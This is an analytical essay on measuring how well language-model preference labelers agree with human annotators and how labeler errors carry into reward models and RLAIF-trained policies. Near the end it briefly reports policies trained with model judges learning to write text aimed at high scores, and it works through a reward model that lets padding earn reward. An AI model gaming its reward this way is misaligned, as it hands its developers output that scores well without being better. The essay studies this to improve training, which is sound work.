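PaLM 2 Large agreed with the annotators on 78.0% of the summary pairs. Lee and colleagues argue that this is good in absolute terms, because Stiennon and colleagues estimated that people agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same collection. But the human and model figures come from different kinds of pairs, and a labeler can score higher than the rate at which two people agree.

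### Who agreed with whom

Stiennon and colleagues reported several agreement rates. They left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, and the ± is one standard error.

| People compared | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | Two summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Two summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model | 73% ± 4 |
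| Labelers with researchers | The reward model's training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Labelers with each other | The reward model's training data | 72% |
| Researchers with each other | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

Lee and colleagues took their range from the first two rows, which both involve OpenAI's researchers. But they compared PaLM 2 with the hired labelers' choices, so the 72% agreement between two labelers is a closer comparison. PaLM 2's 78% looks even better against that 72%.

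The choice of pairs matters more. Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs where the annotator had been confident, but none of the human figures has this restriction. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, so using easier pairs could well account for a few points.

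Stiennon and colleagues' quality checks provide a human comparison for confident choices. For each labeler, they looked for the confidence level above which that person's choices should agree with the researchers' 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because these thresholds varied from person to person, whereas Lee and colleagues used the same one for everybody. Still, it suggests that PaLM 2 did about as well as a person on these pairs, not clearly better.

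### Why a perfect labeler could score 85%

Suppose that every pair has an underlying preference, which each annotator matches with probability a, and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both match the preference or both miss it, so their agreement is

$$g = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Solving for a, and taking the solution above one half, gives

$$a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2g-1}}{2}$$

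If two people agree on 75% of pairs, a is 0.854. A perfect labeler, which always matches the underlying preference, would therefore agree with a single annotator on about 85% of pairs and disagree on the rest because of the annotator's mistakes.

The same reasoning works for an imperfect labeler. If it matches the underlying preference with probability m, its agreement with an annotator is

$$s = ma + (1-m)(1-a)$$

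With s at 0.78 and a at 0.854, m is 0.896, so PaLM 2 would match the underlying preference on about 90% of pairs, compared with 85% for a person.

That result depends heavily on how often people would have agreed with each other on the pairs PaLM 2 judged. The next table shows the calculation for several possible rates.

| Two people agree on | One person matches the underlying preference on | PaLM 2 Large matches it on |
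|---|---|---|
| 72% | 83% | 92% |
| 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 78% | 87% | 87% |
| 80% | 89% | 86% |
| 85% | 92% | 83% |

On these assumptions, the model is more accurate than a typical annotator only if people agree with each other on fewer than 78% of the pairs. Comparing a labeler's agreement rate with inter-annotator agreement is therefore a reasonable way to compare the labeler with one person, provided that both figures come from the same pairs. The comparison doesn't show how much the labeler could still improve.

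Mistakes in the human labels also make the differences between prompts look smaller than they are. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, each additional percentage point of agreement corresponds to 1.4 points of accuracy on the underlying preference. The 1.9-point gain in agreement from the best summary prompt would then be a 2.7-point gain in accuracy.

### What the calculation assumes

Real pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose everybody agrees on half of the pairs, and on the other half the summaries are so similar that people choose at random. Two people would again agree on 75% of pairs, but now even the best possible labeler would score only 75%, because it can't predict random choices. If annotators choose independently and agree on 75% of pairs, the ceiling can be anywhere between 75% and 85%. The agreement rate between people is thus the lowest value the ceiling can have.

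For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labelers on pairs with enough labels, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally difficult, the calculation would predict a rise to about 78%. If all the disagreement came from coin tosses, agreement would have stayed at 72%, because a majority vote would predict the researchers' choices no better than a single label. The summaries therefore seem closer to the first case, with a ceiling well above the agreement between two people.

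The majority vote can't separate mistakes from differences in taste, though. Suppose 85% of people prefer the second summary of the beach post because it mentions the man's nerves, and 15% prefer the first because it is shorter. The algebra is the same as if the 15% had made a mistake, but they haven't, and the "underlying preference" is just the majority's. A labeler with the highest possible agreement would side with the majority on every pair.

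The model may also make some of the same mistakes as the annotators. If both tend to prefer a longer summary even when it is worse, they will agree on some pairs because both are wrong. Suppose the annotators are wrong on 15% of pairs and the model on 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 3% of pairs, and agreement should be about 71%. If both are wrong on 6.5% instead, agreement rises to 78%. Assuming independent mistakes would then lead to an estimate that the model matches the underlying preference on 90% of pairs, when it matches on only 80%. Annotators can also share mistakes with each other, which raises inter-annotator agreement without making the labels any better.

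### One label, a majority or only the clear cases

A labeler's score also depends on how many people labelled each pair and which pairs the researchers kept. The next table covers the labeler that scores 78% against single labels, under the same assumptions, including that two people agree on 75% of pairs.

| Human label | Pairs kept | Score of a perfect labeler | Score of this labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
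| One annotator's choice | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Majority of three annotators | 100% | 94% | 85% |
| Only pairs where all three agreed | 62.5% | 99.5% | 89% |

The labeler's score rises by 11 points without any change in its answers. In practice, keeping only unanimous pairs would probably raise it more, because those pairs also tend to be easier, which the calculation does not account for.

Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was about 86% to 87% accurate on MT-Bench, but this figure covers only unanimous votes, so it can't show that GPT-4o was a better labeler than PaLM 2.

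Keeping only clear cases can be sensible when a developer wants to check that a labeler gets the obvious pairs right, but such a test won't show the effect of a prompt that changes the labeler's verdict only on close pairs. Filtering isn't necessarily good for training data, either. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but that the low-confidence labels were still worth including.

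### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that two people would reach by guessing. The best known is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. When the two labels are equally common, p_e is 0.5, so 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56, and two people who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of 0.50. PaLM 2 Extra Small agreed with the annotators on 62.7% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.25.

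When the order of the responses is random, kappa only rescales the agreement rate. It becomes useful when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a dataset lists the preferred response first in 90% of pairs, and a labeler answers "1" for 90% of pairs. They would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so an agreement of 80% is worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.11.

Kappa also helps when studies offer different numbers of options. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports both raw agreement and kappa for several datasets, using a version of kappa for more than two annotators. On its MT-Bench sample, which has three possible answers, experts agreed with each other on 66% of comparisons, for a kappa of 0.49. This is close to the 0.50 for two people who agree on 75% of two-way choices. Most of the nine-point difference in raw agreement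 comes from the third option.

The correction doesn't remove the effect of filtering. If researchers drop the difficult pairs, kappa rises along with the raw percentage.

### Labels that are right by construction

Many RewardBench labels are correct by construction, so a sufficiently careful labeler could score close to 100% on those pairs. Inter-annotator agreement is the wrong benchmark for them, because the correct label would stay the same even if half of all programmers missed a bug.

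The small Qwen3 model's score of 89.7% on RewardBench with thinking switched on therefore measures something different from PaLM 2's 78% on summaries. The RewardBench score partly measures how often the model found an error, while PaLM 2's score measures how often it chose the same summary as one freelancer. A better model could avoid most of the mistakes in the Qwen3 model's remaining 10%, but a large part of PaLM 2's remaining 22% may be impossible for any model to eliminate.

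A prompt can also make a labeler better at finding errors without making it better at predicting what people prefer. For example, an instruction to check every line of code should help a labeler find a bug, but it gives no information about whether people prefer a short summary or a complete one.

### A judge and seven readers

Short stories are an extreme case, because readers hardly agree about them. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by models that don't reason before answering. Seven students of English or psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, read 60 pairs of stories based on 20 premises. They had to pick a winner from each pair without knowing which model had written which story.

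The judge was an ensemble of prompts for two Llama models and one Qwen model. It scored each story separately on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and chose the story with the higher average. On an older set of stories, its scores had a fairly good correlation of 0.644 with people's average ratings.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
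|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

Two readers picked the same story in 51.9% of cases, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.038, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. None of the readers' three preferences was statistically significant.

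This judge would look acceptable by the standard that Lee and colleagues used for PaLM 2. It chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, so it must have matched between 54% and 57% of the individual votes, slightly above the rate at which two readers agreed with each other. A rule that always picked the reasoning model's story would have matched 55.2%. When people disagree this much, a labeler can beat inter-annotator agreement just by favoring the slightly more popular side.

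Some exaggeration is unavoidable when a labeler has to name a winner. If 60% of readers prefer GPT-5's story in every pair, a labeler that always sides with the majority will choose GPT-5 100% of the time. A soft label of 0.6 would preserve the split, if the labeler's probabilities were that accurate. But this exaggeration can't explain the DeepSeek result, where the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs even though most votes went to V3. The judge had a separate preference, which sentence length explains only in part. Stories with shorter sentences tended to score higher, and GPT-5 wrote much shorter sentences than GPT-4o, but the two DeepSeek models barely differed in sentence length.

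The researchers argue that the readers disagreed because they had different tastes, not because they were careless. The readers kept a steady pace, and removing any one of them changed the results by at most 4.1 points. They also seemed to care about different qualities. For two of them, engagement and authenticity counted most towards the overall choice, while others gave weight to nearly every quality. For six of the seven, the overall choice agreed well with their verdict on at least one quality (kappa between 0.47 and 0.83).

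This last point is weaker than it looks, because a reader who picked a story on a whim might then have rated it higher on empathy too. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. If readers had chosen at random, all seven would have agreed on about one pair in 60, so three is only mild evidence of shared judgement. Nobody in this study read a story twice. A better test would have the same person judge the same pair again some weeks later. If the choices stayed the same, the differences between readers would be a matter of taste.

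### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Inter-annotator agreement and a labeler's score are both estimates, so a developer who wants to replace human annotators with a model needs a statistical comparison. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test for this purpose. It requires at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items.

The test holds out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person matches the remaining annotators better. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have labelled the beach post, and the developer holds out Carla. Anna, Ben and the model chose Summary 2, but Carla chose Summary 1, so the model does better on this item. If Anna and Ben had chosen different summaries, the model and Carla would each have matched one of them, and both would have received credit.

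After going through all the items, the developer uses a t-test to check whether the model did at least nearly as well as Carla. The model may fall short of her by a margin because it costs less, and Calderon and colleagues set that margin at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The developer repeats this for Anna and Ben and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

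None of the six models from 2024 passed on MT-Bench. GPT-4o came closest, matching the experts' majority vote on 68% of comparisons. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, so a developer who compared only these two figures might have concluded that GPT-4o was good enough.

Changing the prompt made some difference. On samples of 100 MT-Bench comparisons, GPT-4o beat an average of 16% of the experts with a plain prompt, 13% with four examples and 40% when it reasoned first, which is still less than half. On ratings of news summaries, four examples raised the share of experts that GPT-4o-mini beat from 0% to 77%. Calderon and colleagues think the examples helped models use the rating scale as people did, a benefit that shouldn't carry over to a choice between two responses.

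The test works best when the same people have labelled the same items, which is rare in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version that needs at least three labels per item, which can come from anyone. The software draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the items. The model passes if disagreement grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples.

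Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35.3%. The rate was also 35.3% with examples, and it was 37.3% with a plain prompt and 41.3% with a majority vote over the three prompts. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised it to 47.3%, but choosing after seeing the results inflates that figure, as it did with the best of eleven prompts. The dataset mattered far more than the prompt, with every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness.

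On MultiPref, a collection of preferences between chatbot responses, agreement among three people had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24 and Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12. The allowed drop is about 0.07, so Llama, with a drop of 0.16, was clearly not an acceptable substitute.

Disagreement among annotators makes the older test harder for a model to pass, because the comparison becomes noisier, but it makes the newer test easier, because the allowance grows. When Omar and colleagues simulated a model that answers at random, it began to pass the newer test once human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which for a balanced choice between two responses means that people agree about 60% of the time. Agreement was below that level in most of their preference datasets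 for images, video and speech, and it is also below it among the readers of the 60 stories.

A model can also pass overall while failing for a particular group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all the annotators. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed, because the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

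Most of OpenAI's summary pairs have only one label, so a developer would have to pay for more labels to run either test on them. At 67 cents per label, three labels for each of 100 pairs would cost about $200.

### When both responses are acceptable

Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. If a rater thinks both summaries of the beach post are fine but has to choose one, the choice is close to arbitrary. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this format forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater selects every reasonable answer. Forced choice captures less information when more than one answer is reasonable under the instructions.

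Two raters who find both summaries acceptable agree completely and would give identical response sets, but if forced to choose one summary, they would pick different ones about half the time. An inter-annotator agreement of 75% could therefore come from people with different preferences, or from people who agree on half of the pairs and have no preference on the rest. Response sets can distinguish these cases, and a tie option does much the same when there are only two responses.

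Response sets also let a developer score the labeler more fairly, by counting its choice as correct whenever the rater found that response acceptable. An arbitrary human choice then no longer counts against the labeler. With forced choices, no preamble, rationale or set of examples can raise expected agreement above 50% on pairs where people pick at random.

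## Does a labeler that agrees more with people train a better model?

Lee and colleagues tested this directly only once, by training two summarising models, each on labels from a different prompt. People preferred the model trained on the labels that agreed more with human annotators, but one pair of training runs is weak evidence, and other results in the same paper suggest the opposite. Other studies suggest that the kind of mistake a labeler makes matters as much as how often it makes mistakes.

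### Two policies from two prompts

Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models, called policies, that differed only in the prompt used to generate their preference labels. Labels from the base prompt agreed with human judgements 76.1% of the time, and labels from the prompt with a detailed preamble and reasoning agreed 78.0% of the time.

Human raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. Longer summaries tend to win such comparisons, so the researchers fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths. For summaries of equal length, the model predicted that the second policy would win 55% of the time.

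The 59% is significantly different from 50%, which shows that the raters preferred this policy's summaries to the other's, but not that the better labels were the reason. Two policies trained on identical labels would also differ, because reinforcement learning involves random sampling. Lee and colleagues also chose each final version partly by reading a dozen examples. Even if the prompt had no effect, either policy would have had an even chance of coming out ahead. Ruling out luck would require repeated training runs. If six pairs of runs all favoured the same prompt, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 3%.

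The paper's other results suggest how much such comparisons vary. The first policy won 63% of comparisons against the model that training started from, and the second won 67%. In the paper's main experiment, a policy trained on labels from the same prompt as the second policy's won 71%. After correction for length, the second policy did better, winning 63% compared with 59% in the main experiment. Both of these 4-point gaps are as large as the one between the two prompts.

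A much bigger difference in agreement also had surprisingly little effect. Lee and colleagues trained another policy on labels from PaLM 2 Extra Small, which agreed with the annotators on only 62.7% of pairs. That policy beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and after correction for length both policies won 59% of the time. Raters never compared the two policies directly, and doing so might have revealed a difference. Still, if a 1.9-point gain in agreement reliably produced a 59% win rate, a 15.3-point loss should have made the policy clearly worse.

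### The reward models ranked the other way

The labels are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Lee and colleagues tested how often the reward model gave the higher score to the summary that people had chosen. On held-out pairs, the reward model trained on the base prompt's labels did so 77.9% of the time. The one trained on the detailed prompt's labels did so only 74.2% of the time, even though those labels had agreed more with people and led to a policy that beat the base prompt's.

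There are several possible explanations:

- The two measures used different pairs. Agreement covered only summaries where the annotator had been confident, while the held-out set may have included closer calls. The detailed prompt could be better on clear pairs and worse on close ones.
- The held-out pairs contain summaries from OpenAI's older models. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score the new policy's summaries, and it may be good at one and poor at the other.
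- The detailed prompt asked for a rationale, and the sharper labels that result teach the reward model larger differences in score. Unless the developer rescales the scores, they outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy changes more. Accuracy doesn't register this, because it only counts which summary scored higher.
- Chance may have played a part, since the paper gives one accuracy figure per set of labels. Starting the reward model from a different version of PaLM 2 Extra Small changed its accuracy by 1.2 points, which is less than the 3.7-point gap but not negligible.

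Another experiment in the paper makes the second explanation more plausible. Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had PaLM 2 Extra Small score each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. Raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model on the same labeler's preferences, or 56% after correction for length. The researchers suspect that a reward model becomes "stale" as the policy's summaries grow less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

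### Human labels against AI labels

The same mismatch appears when people supply the labels instead of the model. The table shows how accurately the reward models predicted held-out human choices and how the raters judged the final policies.

| Task | Reward model, human labels | Reward model, AI labels | Raters' verdict on the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | AI-labelled policy preferred 50% of the time |
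| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | AI-labelled policy preferred 52% of the time |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of replies harmless with AI labels, 76% with human labels |

After correction for length, the policies trained on AI labels did about as well as those trained on human labels on two tasks, with win rates of 47% and 50% against them. On the third task they did better, with 91% of responses harmless compared with 78%. They achieved these results even though their reward models were less accurate.

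Lee and colleagues point out that the human-trained reward models had an advantage in the accuracy test, because the held-out choices came from the same source as their training labels. The models could learn those annotators' habits, which raises accuracy but doesn't necessarily lead to replies that new raters prefer. For harmlessness, the task also differed, since the original crowdworkers compared two replies while the final raters judged each reply separately as harmless or harmful.

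### Two labelers with the same agreement

Agreement is also a poor guide because it counts all errors equally. Suppose two labelers both agree with people on 80% of pairs. The better response is the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half.

| Pairs | Labeler with random errors | Labeler that favours length |
|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 80% correct | 95% correct |
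| Better response is shorter | 80% correct | 65% correct |
| All pairs | 80% correct | 80% correct |

Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding one amount if it is better and another if it is longer. With the random errors, the model fits the labels exactly if being better is worth log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and being longer is worth nothing. The errors make the better response's lead smaller than with perfect labels, but they don't make the model reward anything people dislike.

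With the other labeler, the rewards for being better and for being longer must add up to log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and differ by log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. That makes the reward 1.78 for being better and 1.16 for being longer. A policy can gain about two-thirds as much reward by padding its answer as by improving it, and padding is usually easier.

Testing the reward models wouldn't reveal the problem, because both score the better response higher in every pair and so have an accuracy of 100%.

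Reinforcement learning then amplifies the bias. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the starting model writes long answers half the time and length is unrelated to quality, the second reward model raises the share of long answers to 76% with β at 1. The share reaches 91% with β at 0.5, although the labeler chose the longer response in only 65% of pairs. With the first reward model, the share stays at 50%.

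The PaLM 2 experiments show some sign of random errors averaging out. The labels from PaLM 2 Extra Small matched human preferences on 62.7% of pairs, but the reward model trained on them matched human preferences on 66.4%. This labeler had a strong position bias. When the responses are in random order, such a bias produces errors unrelated to quality, and the reward model can't learn them because it scores one response at a time. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different pairs.

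### The preference for longer answers

The best-known systematic error in language model labelers is a preference for longer answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model wrote for three creative writing tasks, such as a travel blog about Hawaii. When the lengths differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer.

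Longer answers might have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's choices with human choices in Anthropic's dialogues. Both models agreed with people often when the human choice was the longer response, and much less often when it was the shorter one. The researchers' measure of verbosity bias is based on these two rates and is 0 when they are equal. It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. For comparison, the two rates differ by 0.30 for the invented labeler that favours length.

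Some of this gap may come from the human labels. Annotators in this collection also tended to prefer longer responses, so the pairs where they chose the shorter one may contain more careless choices. The models tested are long outdated, and Saito and colleagues didn't train a policy on the labels.

Models trained on human labels can also learn to write longer summaries, as Lee and colleagues found. Their summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels. Correcting for length lowered the win rate over the starting model from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels, so more than half of each trained model's margin above 50% was associated with length.

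### When better style hides worse answers

A labeler's reliability can also depend on the task. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to label responses for training a 13-billion-parameter model in Chinese and English. They prompted it for reasoning and averaged its scores over both orders of the responses. When people checked samples of 500 pairs, the labels were right 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 tended to reward detail and style even when the answer was wrong.

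Human evaluators preferred the newly trained model to the old one, with a win ratio of 58.1%. But the share of answers they found satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful, fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, both models gave it, but the new model added a long commentary that contained mistakes. The new model often won by adding explanation to answers that were already correct.

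Li and colleagues then changed how they labelled mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The labeler first checked each final answer against a known solution and automatically preferred correct responses to wrong ones. It compared reasoning only among correct responses. Label accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. The policy trained on these labels had a satisfaction rate of 65.0% and a win ratio of 56.9%, better by one measure and slightly worse by the other.

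The evaluation had only 240 prompts, and the fall in satisfaction amounts to 11 answers. Automatic tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding give stronger support. After 360 training steps, the average score had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with the original labels but was still 47.3 with the new ones. The new labels mainly kept the policy from getting worse, since the averages at each run's best point were almost equal, at 47.1 and 47.5.

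More accurate labels for a skill didn't always make the trained model better at it, either. Satisfaction on multiple-choice questions rose from 60% before training to 75% with the new labels, but on mathematics it stayed at 25% with either set of labels. Each category had only 20 prompts, so these figures are very uncertain.

### Changing the labelling method in recent experiments

No known study from 2025 or 2026 changes only the labeler's prompt and has people judge the trained models. *Curriculum-RLAIF* comes closest. It uses Llama 3.3 70B to label the same kind of pairs in two ways. The first follows Constitutional AI, with randomly chosen written principles and an ensemble of labels, and the second follows Lee and colleagues, with reasoning and both response orders. According to the paper, only the labelling method differs.

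The second method produced better policies for all three models on all three tasks, by 1 to 6 percentage points. The paper also gives the accuracy of the reward models for the two smaller models. The table shows the second method's gains in percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain in reward-model accuracy | Gain in the policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma 2B, helpfulness | 11 | 1 |
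| Gemma 2B, summaries | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmlessness | 14 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, helpfulness | 14 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries | 12 | 6 |

In this experiment, unlike in the PaLM 2 test, more accurate reward models were associated with better policies, but how much accuracy improved is a poor guide to how much the policy improved. The experiment also can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of averaging both orders or dropping the principles.

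GPT-4o, rather than people, judged these policies, and it may share some of the labeler's preferences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used both model and human judges in a small blind comparison of a trained policy with its starting point. By majority vote, four models gave the trained policy 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, while human annotators gave it 50.7% and 8.7%. People declared more ties, but excluding ties, the trained policy won about 83% of the time with the models and 85% with people. In that comparison, the models overstated how often the policies differed noticeably, but they agreed with people about which was better.

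Other studies change the labeler itself. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that a policy did better on a Chinese benchmark after training on labels from a specially trained 32-billion-parameter judge than on labels from GPT-4o. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with model judges tended to write text aimed at getting a high score. Measuring agreement on existing responses can't reveal this problem, and the researchers had to add a rule and extra safeguards in the prompt to stop it.

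### Training on the easy pairs first

*Curriculum-RLAIF* also tries to limit the damage from wrong labels without changing the labeler. Llama 3.3 70B disagreed with people most often on pairs where the annotators were least confident, so the method leaves the most difficult pairs until last.

It starts with pairs in which the model was instructed to write one response well and the other badly. These need no labeler, because the intended winner is known. The next pairs match one of these responses with an ordinary one. The last quarter of the data consists of pairs of two ordinary responses, which a language model has to label.

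For Llama 3 8B on summaries, this order gave a win rate of 92% over the starting model, with GPT-4o again as the judge. Training on the same pairs gave 85% with the stages in random order and 81% with the hardest pairs first. Order made a larger difference here than the labelling method. The paper doesn't report how much these results varied across repeated runs.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human set

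A developer who can afford some human labels could add them to the AI labels. Lee and colleagues combined full sets of both for summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone. Xia, Xia and colleagues argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) that mixing the two doesn't generally remove systematic bias in the AI labels, and propose using the human labels to estimate that bias instead.

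Their main method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In simplified form, the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI, large set}} - \left(L_{\text{AI, small set}} - L_{\text{human, small set}}\right)$$

The examples in the small set have both human and AI labels, and the bracket measures how much the loss changes when the AI label replaces the human one. If the labeler tends to pick longer responses, a policy that writes long responses fits the AI labels better than the human ones. The bracket is then negative, and subtracting it raises that policy's loss. If the responses in the small set came from a different model, the method also reweights them.

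Xia and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's summaries by reversing 40% of the human labels at random and restoring the true label for a fifth of the pairs. In the less random of two sampling settings, ordinary DPO on the mixture won 65.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The corrected method won 78.8%, close to the 80.4% for training on all the true labels. But the method is meant to remove systematic bias, and these reversals were random. The test also didn't include a policy trained only on the small set of true labels, so it doesn't show how much the AI labels contributed.

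Two further tests are more realistic, because a weaker model supplied the AI labels and a stronger one stood in for people. On dialogues, where the two models agreed on 62% of pairs, correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. On summaries, where they agreed on 78%, a related method raised it only from 77.6% to 79.0%, while training on the stronger model's labels throughout gave 84.3%. The stronger model also judged the results, so the win rates favour policies that match its preferences.

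The theory behind the method gives agreement a more modest value than the 59% win rate suggests. One part of the bound on the policy's shortfall grows with

$$\sqrt{\nu / n}$$

where ν is the rate at which the labeler disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep this part the same. Raising agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% lowers disagreement from 23.9% to 22.0%, which would save about 8% of the human labels.
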